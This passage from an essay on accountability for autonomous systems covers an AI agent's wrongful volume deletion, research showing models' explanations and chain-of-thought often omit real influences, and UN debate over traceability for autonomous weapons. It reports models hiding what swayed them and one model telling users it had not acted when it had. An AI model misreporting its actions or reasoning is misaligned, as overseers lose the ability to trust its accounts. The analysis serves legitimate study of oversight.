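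The estimate also applies only to the environment the trials came from. If the company buys a competitor, the agent may face 400 volumes instead of 20, with tags that follow different rules, and the old trials give no bound on its error rate there. Similarly, an estimate from testing a tank-hunting weapon in a desert doesn't apply on farmland. Nor does an estimate for one version of a model apply to a new version.

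### Asking the agent why

Crane wrote in the title of a post about PocketOS that the agent had "confessed in writing". The agent wrote this account after the deletion because Crane asked for one. It had its instructions and command history, so it could write a plausible explanation much as an outside reader could, whether or not that explanation described what had caused the deletion. An angry user's question also encourages an agent to apologize.

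An agent's command log can confirm some of what the agent says, such as that it never looked up which environment used a volume. A statement that it "guessed" is much harder to check, because the log can show that a lookup is missing but not what the model assumed.

Experiments gave reasons to distrust such accounts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

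The reasoning a model writes before answering can also omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An agent might likewise choose a volume because it came first on the list, but give only its tag as the reason.

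However, models can sometimes describe their own choices accurately. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two versions of GPT-4o to apply particular weights to the features of things such as apartments when choosing between them. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy, and further training made their reports more accurate. Choosing among volumes by tag, age and use is a similar task. The researchers knew the true weights and could check the reports against them, but an investigator usually can't.

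These were all older models, and newer ones may explain themselves better. But in some runs of Liu and colleagues' tests of 2026 models, a model acted and then told the user it hadn't, which is a more basic error than giving the wrong reason.

Rerunning the choice gives better evidence than asking the agent why it made it. An investigator with a full record can restore the list of volumes, run the same version of the model 20 times, then change one tag and run it another 20 times. If the agent chooses vol-0a31 in 19 of the first 20 runs and 3 of the second 20, the tag affected the choice, whatever explanation the agent gives. The reruns show what influences the agent in that situation, though they can't establish for certain what happened in the original run. The agent's explanation is still useful for deciding which tag or date to change first.

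### Traceability in the UN text

Governments argued in 2026 about whether weapons should have to leave evidence of this sort. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS) did not require traceability. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants noticed in January that earlier wording on traceability was missing. In March, Stop Killer Robots called for the wording to be restored in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group. By June, a new draft had restored it. According to Sari's Lieber Institute post, this draft required a weapon's critical functions, which include selecting targets, to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

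In the United Nations transcript of the final session, the clearest argument for keeping all four words comes from Pakistan's delegate. He or she said that a person can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful only if the weapon's behavior is predictable and reliable, and that nobody can properly investigate the attack afterward or hold individuals to account unless the behavior is traceable and explainable. Turkey's delegate said that it was unsettled how to establish individual responsibility when no person had chosen the target. The chair replied that the draft included such terms because of that difficulty.

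Russia objected that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and the United Arab Emirates said the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition. The United States argued that existing law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It proposed testing the weapon's reliability instead, including how well the weapon identifies and selects targets. In another United Nations transcript, Australia said the terms have separate technical meanings, which made drafting harder.

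The objection about meaning is fair. "Traceable" could mean that a weapon stores the evidence for each choice, as in the record of the deleted volume, or only that its developers documented how they built it. The US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI use the word in roughly the second sense. They require that personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A weapon could meet that requirement and still leave no evidence of why it attacked a particular truck.

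It is unclear whether the nonbinding text that the group adopted on September 4 kept the wording. The chair's later summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, mentions a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but doesn't mention traceability. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate regretted that "important paragraphs" had been deleted, but didn't say which ones.

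Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the British organization takes its name, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In these national reviews, lawyers judge a type of weapon before anyone uses it. They can ask for the tests described above, with varied candidates and enough independent trials, but the article doesn't require the weapon to record its choices.

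The December draft would have extended these reviews to modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This makes sense because retraining a recognizer can change which objects it matches even if the rest of the weapon stays the same. But outsiders learn little from the reviews. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated on the last day of the session that each country conducts reviews under its own obligations, and that the text should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

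### When the weapon destroys itself

A software agent still exists after a wrong deletion, and so does its harness. A Harpy blows up with its target, along with whatever it had stored. An investigator would have to look elsewhere:

| What the investigator wants to know | Where the evidence might be |
|---|---|
| The search area, the signature library and the confidence a match needed | The launching unit's files |
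| What the weapon hit, and when | The wreckage, witnesses, satellite images |
| Which signal it followed | A recording by another receiver in the area |
| How well that signal matched, and which others the weapon rejected | Only data the weapon transmitted, or a memory chip that survived |

Investigators can usually reconstruct what people decided before the launch, provided the unit kept its files. Those decisions are also the most important evidence about a commander's guilt, which depends on what she knew and intended. The weapon's own choice is much harder to reconstruct. Engineers can run the same software on another receiver's recording, but that receiver was in a different place and picked up the signals at different strengths. The rerun therefore shows only what the weapon would have done with that recording.

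The remedy is to have the weapon transmit its record before it strikes. The record for one radar match could be very small, containing the signal's main features, the score and the next-best candidates. Breaking radio silence matters less at this point than earlier in the flight, because the weapon is about to reveal its position anyway. But the enemy may jam the transmission, or the weapon may be too far from any friendly receiver. A weapon with a camera could also send its last images. These might show that the weapon attacked a bulldozer, but not which features led the recognizer to classify the bulldozer as a tank.

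Safety rules can make the problem worse. The December draft suggested that autonomous weapons be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. If a weapon finds no target and destroys itself, the evidence of everything it considered and rejected is lost. Investigators then have evidence mainly from attacks, and can't tell how often the weapon nearly attacked something else. Deactivation would preserve the weapon's memory, but the enemy might recover the weapon and learn which radars are in its library.
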